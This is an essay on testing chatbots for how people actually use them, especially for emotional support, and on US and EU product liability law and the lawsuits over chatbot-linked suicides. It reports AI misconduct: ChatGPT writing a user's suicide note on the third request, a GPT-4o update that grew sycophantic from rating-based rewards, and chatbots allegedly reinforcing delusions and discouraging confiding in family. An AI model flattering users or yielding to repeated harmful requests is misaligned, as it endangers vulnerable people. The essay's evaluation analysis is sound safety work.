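# Building AI safety evaluations from observed use instead of intended use

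## Intended use, foreseeable use and how chatbots are tested

Before a company releases a chatbot, it runs safety evaluations on the underlying model. The model answers batches of test prompts, and a person or a program marks each reply as acceptable or not. Developers usually base the prompts on the product's stated purposes and the abuses they expect. People then use the chatbot for therapy, companionship, medical questions and decisions about their own lives. Building evaluations from observed use means finding out what people do with a system and testing it for that.

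Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and job hunting in the autumn of 2024, and she mostly used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, for ordinary things like recipes, her résumé, cover letters and puppy names. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on her log of nearly 1,800 pages, reports that she also gave it a popular prompt from Reddit that set it up as a therapist named Harry. Over that autumn and winter she asked about psychiatric drugs and dosages, and she told Harry she was having suicidal thoughts, which her human therapist did not know about. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from confiding in people, though one log isn't enough to establish that.

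Rottenberg used a chatbot as a therapist without switching products. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, reports that this is generally how it happens: people use the tool they already have for writing and everyday questions, without first choosing a mental health product. Woebot and Therabot were built for mental health and were tested for that use in randomized trials. A general assistant used as a therapist has only whatever testing it received as an assistant.

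### Intended, foreseeable and off-label use

Intended use is the purpose a developer states for a product in its terms, instructions and marketing. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC define it similarly in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). They add that if the manufacturer's material doesn't specify an intended use, it is whatever people can generally expect of the product.

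A general assistant needs that fallback, because OpenAI's documents settle some of Rottenberg's requests and leave others open. Section 9 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) excludes "the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition" from the intended use. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice". Questions about dosages fall outside the intended use on that wording. Talking through a bad week is harder to place. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain no ban on a person seeking emotional support; the nearest entry stops people from building tools that give others advice requiring a licence, and from implying that the AI holds professional credentials. (All three documents took effect in their present form after Rottenberg's death.)

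Foreseeable use is any use, including misuse, that a reasonable developer should expect, whether or not the developer wants it. Engineers call the unwanted uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, covers uses the supplier did not intend but which may follow from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note in ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, the Serbian standards institute's version, extends this to lay as well as professional users, and to unintentional misuse. *Safety aspects*, the international guide for people who draft standards, also covers vulnerable consumers.

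"Misuse" is an unfortunate word for this, since it sounds like an accusation. CEN and CENELEC apply it to people who depart from the instructions in good faith, and they keep "abuse" for bad faith. They also tell standards writers where to look when deciding what counts as foreseeable: past use of the same or similar products, accident information, and knowledge of common human behaviour. A chatbot developer can collect all of that. (Courts have their own tests of foreseeability.)

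Emotional support is clearly a foreseeable use by this standard, because OpenAI expects distressed users. Its spokesperson told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise signs that someone may be at risk, and in May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature that can alert a contact the user has chosen.

Off-label use is use for a purpose the developer does not state or endorse. The term comes from medicine, where it does not imply wrongdoing. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains that doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose when they judge it medically appropriate, sometimes because no approved drug exists for the condition. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) applied the term to general chatbots and called their use for mental health "inevitable". The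 comparison is loose, because an off-label drug has passed a regulator's review for at least one use, and a clinician decides whether to try it for another. A general chatbot has had no such review, and the user usually decides alone.

### Malicious misuse

Most safety tests were written to catch deliberate misuse, which is a different problem from off-label use. *Guidelines* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, concerns the risk that people will deliberately use models to cause harm, for example by asking for a weapon recipe or a phishing email. In such cases, the harm falls on other people, a tester can usually see the problem in a single message, and the model should refuse.

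Off-label users act in good faith and mostly risk harm to themselves. Their messages often look harmless when read one at a time. Refusal may also be the wrong response, because a stock apology is arguably one of the worse replies to someone who has just disclosed something painful.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes current safety evaluation as centred on dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and on general tendencies such as deception and bias. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks (published, reusable test sets) cover only known risks that their developers had defined beforehand. The 170 include bias tests as well as attacks, so the figure does not give the share aimed at malicious users.

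Off-label use and prohibited content can overlap. Rottenberg asked ChatGPT to write her suicide note. It refused twice, then wrote the note the third time. OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services to facilitate suicide, so a test for prohibited content could well include that request, although nobody would call her malicious. Whether the test would have caught the failure depends on how the tester built it.

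### The parts of an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is the set of tests a model goes through before or after release. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots with a suite that has all the standard parts.

GovTech began with categories of harm: undesirable content, specialised advice (medical, legal, financial) and political content. It assembled 1,600 basic prompts, then applied templates for tricking a model into compliance to get 33,600 harder ones. It sent the prompts to each chatbot, and a grader labelled each reply as acceptable or not under a written rule. A grader can be a person or a model, and GovTech found that another language model did this best. The safety score, or pass rate, is the share of prompts that received a safe reply.

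*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts graders into code (which might check whether a reply contains a certain string), models working from a rubric, and humans. Code graders are cheap but brittle. Testers use human graders, who are slow and expensive, to check the model graders. Anthropic also recommends running each task several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

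The pass rate depends heavily on the grader's rule, which often comes from the intended use. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner may want it to avoid any prompt about self-harm because of liability. A kind and medically sound reply would then count as a failure. That rule is defensible for a refund chatbot but would be a bad way to grade a general assistant.

Official guidance is more helpful for running tests than for writing them, so someone still has to decide what the prompts are about. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers setting objectives, selecting and running benchmarks, and reporting the results, and NIST concedes that such tests cannot meet every objective. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, explicitly leaves out how evaluators should build their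 own evaluations.

### Where the intended use enters a test

In an invented test item, a user tells a general assistant that they have slept badly for weeks and feel they have worn their friends out, and asks for a plan for getting through the evenings alone. The model replies with a tidy schedule of a walk, a bath and no screens after ten. The evaluator has to decide whether this reply passes.

Whether the reply passes depends first on the category. A tester working from the stated purpose would file the item under everyday planning and check whether the schedule is sensible. A tester with a list of harms might file it under self-harm and check for dangerous content. The reply passes both checks. It looks worse under a category for emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, because the model has helped someone withdraw from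 their friends without asking why. Testing for intended use can also remove a category altogether. GovTech would not run its medical advice tests on a biology tutor, since the tutor is supposed to discuss medical content. That is reasonable for biology lessons, but a student might also ask the tutor about a lump they have found on their body.

Goh and colleagues recommend prompts that reflect real user interactions and clearly target a single risk, but these two aims conflict. A prompt that makes its risk obvious is easy to grade, but the invented user never mentions a mental health problem, and Rottenberg at one point asked for a morning routine.

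Then there is conversation length. Many tests send one message to a fresh conversation, which suits a product that people consult for quick answers. A test that asked for the suicide note once would probably have recorded a refusal, and a pass. Even without any drift in the model's behaviour, small failure rates add up over a long conversation. If each reply independently has a 99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that a hundred replies in a row are all acceptable is

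$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The figure is only a guide, because failures are probably not independent. A model that has failed once in a conversation may well fail again. Even so, a 99% pass rate on single messages is much less reassuring for a chatbot used as a substitute therapist than for one used to find recipes.

The last choice is who the user is, which is easy to overlook because the tester may never write it down. Kempermann and colleagues point out that a grader with no information about the person falls back on an implicit "average user". They propose measuring user welfare safety, which is how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances. The evening schedule is fine for someone with plenty of friends who wants a quiet week, but it is a poor answer for someone who has told nobody how bad things are.

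### Three ways for evidence of use to enter

Stated-purpose evaluation takes its test cases from a system's intended use and from a list of harms drawn up in advance. Usage-based evaluation bases its categories, prompts or weights on evidence of what people do with the system. A test suite can base any one of the three on this evidence without the others.

Changing the test categories is the easiest step for a developer. If many people turn out to use an assistant for companionship, the developer can add emotional reliance to the list, and staff can write the prompts without using private conversations. A missing category can leave a serious problem undetected. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not, when it shipped a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that it soon had to withdraw. But if a developer changes only the categories,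 staff still have to guess how a lonely person writes.

Testers can instead draw prompts from real material. Anthropic advises teams to turn failures that users report into test cases, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a great start. Kempermann and colleagues collected 1,452 health posts and 1,248 finance posts from Reddit, used language models to select those that asked for advice, and had another model write general questions based on them. This protects privacy and gives uniform prompts, but loses some of the messiness that made the originals realistic. A suite of past failures is good for checking that old faults stay fixed, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the tester chose cases where the model had already failed.

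Weights address that question of frequency. An unweighted pass rate treats a thousand prompts about a rare request and a thousand about a common one as equally important. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence in real use}.$$

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given feature, and it matters which. A person who mentions despair once in a thousand messages counts fully toward the share of users and hardly at all toward the share of messages. Yu and colleagues work per query. They take refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate prompts, which looks like a near tie. Self-harm made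 up about 5 in 10,000 real queries and hate about 14 in 10,000, so the products are roughly 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 15,000. (Two other rows of their table contain slips. Their inputs give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, where they print 0.0115 and 0.0012.)

The formula illustrates weighting well but is a poor final method. It counts every reply that isn't a refusal as exposure to harm, which works for requests for forbidden content but works badly for off-label use. It also ranks self-harm lowest of the four categories, although a single failure there could lead to a death. Yu and colleagues themselves want severity to count alongside likelihood. Weights can only rescale the categories a suite already has, so a use that nobody listed gets a weight of zero, however common it is.

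The evidence for this comes from five main sources. Usage logs are the developer's records of real conversations. They can show what people ask for and how often, but seldom what happened to them afterwards. In surveys, researchers question a sample of the population, so they can reach users of every product and ask about feelings and motives that people may never type. Incident reports, including complaints, lawsuits and news stories like Rottenberg's, describe serious harm in detail but don't show how many similar conversations ended well. In replayed conversations, a developer cuts off a real conversation after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply, to find the model's failures early. In experiments with people, researchers assign volunteers to different chatbots or different ways of using one, and measure what changes in the volunteers.

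## What the law says about uses a developer did not intend

American courts considered this question in the 1960s, in cases about car crashes. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design for crashes because crashing is not an intended use of a car. Most courts had rejected that argument by the late 1970s, and the rule they adopted now shapes lawsuits about chatbots. US medical device law and EU law take different approaches, and a chatbot developer may be subject to all three.

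### Car crashes and "intended use"

Roy Evans died when another car hit his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon from the left at an intersection and the side collapsed on him. The lawsuit over his death argued that General Motors should have fitted rails along the sides of the frame, as a rival did. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit rejected the claim by two votes to one. The majority accepted that GM could foresee collisions, but held that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. They reasoned that GM also knew people sometimes drove into lakes, yet nobody thought it had to fit pontoons. They applied the same logic to testing and so made stated-purpose evaluation a rule of law, under which GM's tests had to show only that the frame was "reasonably fit for its intended purpose".

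Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and he thought GM owed buyers reasonable protection from accidents that it expected and that careful drivers could not avoid.

Two years later another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, sided with Kiley in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was in a head-on collision in a Chevrolet Corvair, whose solid steering shaft began a few inches in front of the front tyres. The crash drove the shaft back towards his head. GM again said that it did not intend its cars to crash, but the judges called this reading of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. A company that sells cars for use on the road is therefore selling them for use where crashes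 happen.

The ruling did not require GM to build a crash-proof car, and manufacturers were still not liable for uses that were both unintended and unforeseeable. The court allowed Larsen's claim to go ahead but did not find GM liable. But other courts later adopted its reasoning. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), about a truck driver who died after his fuel tank caught fire, the Seventh Circuit reconsidered its own decision in *Evans* and conceded that the *Evans* rule was now in "a distinct minority".

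*Larsen* does not quite settle off-label use, because a driver who crashes is still using the car as a car, whereas someone who asks a writing assistant for therapy has chosen a different purpose. Later doctrine covers both cases. The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025) limits a supplier's duty to uses "for a purpose or in a manner which could reasonably be foreseen". A misuse the supplier did not intend therefore ends its liability only if the misuse was also unforeseeable.

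The same rule appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, explains that under the Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability, a maker is responsible only for reasonably foreseeable uses, but that these can include foreseeable misuse and alteration of the product. The maker must design against those risks where it reasonably can and warn about the ones that remain.

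People often confuse foreseeable use with sensible use. Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, give the example of someone trimming tall weeds with a power lawn mower. The manufacturer does not intend it, and it may well be careless, but anyone who sells mowers should see it coming. (Adler was a commissioner at the US consumer product safety agency, and the article argues openly for protecting careless consumers.)

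Software can fall under the same rule. The messaging app Snapchat once had a filter that showed how fast the user was travelling. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, a driver was using the filter to record her speed when she crashed into another car. The lower court held that Snapchat's maker owed no duty of care to people hurt by a third party's deliberate misuse. According to a summary by the legal database Justia, the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed and held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in choosing between designs to reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks of harm".

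### Medical devices and the maker's intent

US medical device law applies, roughly, only to products that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A kitchen scale does not become a medical device just because a dietitian uses it to weigh a patient's lunch.

A company's wording alone does not settle what a product's intended use is. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the current text of 21 CFR 801.4, refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from advertising and other statements, from the product's design, or from how the company distributes it. In one of the regulation's examples, the company's knowledge that people use a product for a purpose it is neither labelled nor advertised for can be evidence that the company intends that use.

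Under a proviso, if the FDA has approved, cleared or exempted a device, the company's knowledge that health care providers use it for something else does not by itself show that the company intends that use.

The proviso replaced a much harsher sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations' earlier *Meaning of intended uses*. That sentence required a manufacturer to supply adequate labelling for another use if it knew of that use, or knew facts that should have alerted it. FDAnews' *FDA Clarifies Its Evaluations for Intended Use* (2020) reports that companies feared mere knowledge would trigger the duty automatically. The FDA replied that it did not, and removed the sentence in 2021. But in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), the FDA rejected some companies' argument that only promotional claims count, citing legislative history that treats actual use by consumers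 as relevant.

The proviso does not cover a general chatbot, because the FDA has not approved or cleared it for anything and the person using it as a therapist is usually not a health care provider. But that does not make the chatbot a medical device. OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, and Congress has exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without any link to disease, which would cover many conversations about sleep and stress. However, OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025 as its best model yet for health questions, and a regulator looking for objective intent could reasonably give that claim more weight than the terms.

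### European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Under these definitions, using a general assistant for emotional support is at least foreseeable misuse, and it becomes part of the intended purpose if the provider advertises it.

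The label matters less than one might expect, because the Act attaches its main duties about misuse to high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, exam grading and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 9 the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, and must take account of data collected after the system is on the market. (Most of the high-risk duties originally had a start date of August 2026, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone.)

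Even for these systems, the wording on testing is narrower than the wording on risk. Tests must help the provider choose suitable safety measures. They must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, measured against thresholds that suit that purpose. This wording leaves room for a reluctant provider to analyse misuse on paper and test only the intended use, though that would be a poor way to choose safety measures.

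The EU AI Act's high-risk list does not include a general chatbot that someone uses for company. A provider that sells its assistant as good for anything might be said to intend high-risk uses such as hiring and exam grading. The Commission addressed such systems in guidance in 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. A business that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A private person who does the same takes on no such duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. So when a user starts using an assistant as a therapist, nobody acquires a duty to test it for that use.

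Developers of the most capable general models have separate duties to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. These risks include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale, so widespread emotional reliance might qualify. But the duties concern effects on society and would not obviously require a test for every use the developer did not intend.

The new Product Liability Directive may matter more for chatbots, because it does not depend on the high-risk list. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse by children. Injured people can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, and a company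 cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability.

However, the preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that bad advice from a chatbot is information. A claimant would reply that the model that generated the advice is software and that the software failed, so courts will have to decide which argument to accept.

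### What courts have decided about chatbots

Very little, so far. Most of what people quote from these cases comes from complaints, which are one side's account.

The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was protected speech.

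This was an early ruling, in which the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested them. *Garcia* is also a limited guide to unintended use, because Character.AI was built for talking to characters, and a teenager who grew attached to one was using the app more or less as designed.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed the harm at least partly on misuse, including unintended and unforeseeable use. It pointed out that its terms required minors to have a parent's permission and barred users from getting around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed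 him to seek help more than 100 times.

"Unintended" gets OpenAI very little under the rule that grew out of *Larsen*. "Unforeseeable" would be a strong defence if OpenAI could prove it. That looks difficult, given that a month earlier the company had published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The estimates came out six months after Adam's death, though, and the legal question is what OpenAI could have foreseen before it. The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI was already detecting this kind of use while it was happening. (Defendants tend to list every defence they might conceivably want, so one word in an answer may not be the centre of OpenAI's case.)

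Many similar lawsuits are now before one court in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 of them at the end of January, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared evidence and legal questions, but it does not decide which side is right. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

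The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a coordinated case brought by Allan Brooks, who says that ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis although he had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), written for Brooks, alleges that his injuries were "the foreseeable consequence" of a decision to cut safety testing short. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another lawsuit, in which the plaintiff says that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions and wants a court to order OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms already exclude treatment, so her request makes sense only if the product is judged by how people use it.

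On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The October suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice.

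These are mostly consumer protection claims, which require the states to show that OpenAI misled people, so the states have less need to argue about intended use. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT operates. An OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users in response. The allegations were untested in court when filed, and the eight states coordinated their filing, so their claims should not be counted as independent findings.

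### Does a foreseeable use have to be tested?

The Brooks complaint moves quickly from foreseeable harm to inadequate testing, but the argument requires several steps in between, and a developer could win at any of them.

One question is what the developer had to foresee. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may be a good answer to a claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody about him, but it is a weaker answer to a claim about testing, because a tester only needs to foresee that some users will talk about violence or suicide, not which ones.

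Next, a duty to take a use into account is only a duty to take reasonable care. The *Larsen* judges quoted a standard account of this, which weighs how likely and how serious a harm is against the burden of preventing it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote the same idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, which is somewhat below what US agencies typically use, a $100,000 test is worth running when it has more than a 1 in 100 chance of preventing one death. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but the comparison explains why a developer should test for suicidal conversations and can leave puppy names alone. Preventing a death also takes more than finding the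 fault. Someone has to be able to fix it, and the cost of the fix belongs in $B$ as well.

American law contains a duty to test. The Eighth Circuit wrote in *Larsen* that a manufacturer must "inspect and ... test for designs that would cause an unreasonable risk of foreseeable injury". Comment m to section 2 of the Restatement limits liability to foreseeable uses, but it also makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before sale and treats them as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed.

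A plaintiff rarely wins a lawsuit just by showing that the developer failed to test for a use. Many courts treat failure to test as part of a claim about bad design or a missing warning, rather than as a separate wrong. The plaintiff then has to show that a reasonable test would have exposed the problem, that a safer design or a better warning was available, and that this change would have prevented the injury.

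ChatGPT wrote Sophie Rottenberg's suicide note only at the third request, so a developer that had tried the request once could truthfully say that the model passed. The argument would then be about whether reasonable testing includes asking again, which depends on what other developers were doing and what researchers knew at the time. The general duty does not specify long conversations, realistic users or any particular pass rate.

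So the inference holds when a use is common enough to expect, the possible harm is serious, and a practical test would probably lead to a fix. It fails for many other foreseeable uses. ArentFox Schiff's *When Must Manufacturers Anticipate Product Misuse?*, a law firm's guide, gives the usual advice that makers need not guard against every conceivable abuse but should evaluate how people may use their products. For a chatbot developer, that is close to an argument for looking at usage before writing the tests.

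### The developer's defences

Causation is probably the strongest defence in the suicide cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so someone else's carelessness does not legally count as its cause, although there are exceptions. Many of the users were already unwell. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and no one can tell from a chat log what he would have done without the chatbot.

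Plaintiffs can use *Larsen* as a partial reply. The Corvair's steering shaft did not cause the collision, so the court would have held GM responsible only for the extra injury that the shaft caused. A court could ask how much worse a chatbot made an existing crisis. However, it is already difficult to separate the harm a car defect caused from the harm the crash would have caused anyway, and nobody has a good way to make the same separation when the harm is despair.

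A user who breaks the terms of service may share the blame for the harm. Adler and Popper cite a case about sauna equipment in which the court reduced the damages because the user had been 35 percent negligent. Blaming the user entirely is much harder. They quote a California decision under which misuse removes the maker's liability only when it is "so highly extraordinary as to be unforeseeable". The terms can even work against a developer, because a rule against discussing self-harm methods shows that someone at the company thought users might discuss them.

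Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a forum from liability for most of what its members post. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the defence fits badly, though it might fit better where the chatbot repeats a web page. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), another case about the speed filter, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a claim about its own design. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases therefore focus their complaints on design as much as they can.

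The free speech defence deserves more respect than it often gets. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, which they then ate. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Most people would not want every publisher of bad advice to be liable for it, and a chatbot's advice about mushrooms looks much like the book's. In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, Goldman similarly objects that the Georgia decision obscures important speech questions with a technical analysis of negligence, and that every internet service must now worry about liability for what criminals do with its tools.

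In *Garcia*, Conway separated the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. That distinction works well for a missing age check but less well for sycophancy, which results from the developer's training choices but reaches the user only as words. Emotional support raises the same difficulty, which is one reason the eventual appeals will matter.

### Does measuring off-label use create liability?

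Some lawyers would advise a developer not to study how people use its model, because the findings could become evidence against it. Suppose a company builds software to count conversations about suicide. The count creates a dated record that a plaintiff can demand to see, and the company can no longer say it had no idea how common these conversations were. If it releases the next model without fixing anything, the plaintiff can argue that it knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. In California, conscious disregard for people's safety can bring punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and are added to the victim's compensation.

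This worry has some basis. The FDA's old rule imposed a labelling duty on companies that knew their products were being put to other uses, and the agency rewrote it after companies complained. Research by social media firms has also come up in court. Plaintiffs suing Meta allege that in 2020 it stopped a study after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta says the study's method was flawed. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a federal judge ordered the company to look again at 300 documents it had marked as confidential legal communications. The plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", and their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege. Fear of lawsuits can evidently change how a company handles its records, but this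 doesn't establish that it stops the company from measuring.

The main reply is that ignorance is a weak defence, because the usual standard covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. Under comment m, a seller that skips reasonable testing is treated as if it had run the tests and read the results. No developer needs private logs to learn that people use chatbots for emotional support, because newspapers and court filings have often described this use since 2025. The first count mostly adds precision to something that was already foreseeable.

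Refusing to test can also look bad in court. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case in which a manager at Ingersoll-Rand, a machinery maker, testified that the company had not tested additional safety features, and called such testing a "complete waste of time". The court concluded that the misuse was foreseeable and that the company had done too little about it. A record of finding a problem, trying a fix and testing again is about the best evidence of reasonable care a developer can have. It also helps against the state lawsuits, because a company accused of making unfounded safety claims will want evidence to support them.

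European law further weakens the case for not looking. The new directive lets a company escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so choosing not to look does not help the company. If a company fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective.

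These replies do not fully answer the objection. A defendant is still worse off if it actually knew about a problem than if a court finds that it should have known, especially where punitive damages are available. US federal evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they generally do not protect the measurements that led to the improvement. A developer is most exposed if it measures a serious problem and then does nothing. A company that does not intend to fix what it finds therefore has a legal reason not to look, and a small developer may be in that position only because it cannot afford the fixes.

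Legislators could leave companies less choice, as laws that require them to report crisis referrals do. They could also borrow from the medical device rule and provide that a developer's knowledge of an off-label use, if it came from measuring that use, does not by itself prove that the developer intended the use or acted carelessly. What the developer did after learning of the use would still count.

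## What tests built on stated purposes have missed

Outsiders usually have to guess whether a reasonable test would have exposed a chatbot's fault, but OpenAI has twice published information that reduces the guesswork. In May 2025, it explained how a bad update to ChatGPT had passed its reviews. In October, it released scores from new tests of a model that people had already been using for weeks.

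### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates models such as GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default in the spring of 2025. Part of the process is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

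OpenAI then put the update through four kinds of review. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. Staff experts also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and looking at their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they used the product.

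The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Both results may well have been accurate, since a model can get better at coding while becoming more sycophantic, and people often enjoy flattery. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, and had not yet made that research part of the process.

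Some staff experts came closest to catching the fault when they said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over that impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites three employees who say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. It also cites four employees who say users in A/B tests were more likely to come back daily to the winning version. People tend to remember their warnings more sharply after a failure, and a company facing lawsuits has reason to choose its words carefully.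 On either account, OpenAI had a warning from people but no measurement to check it against.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

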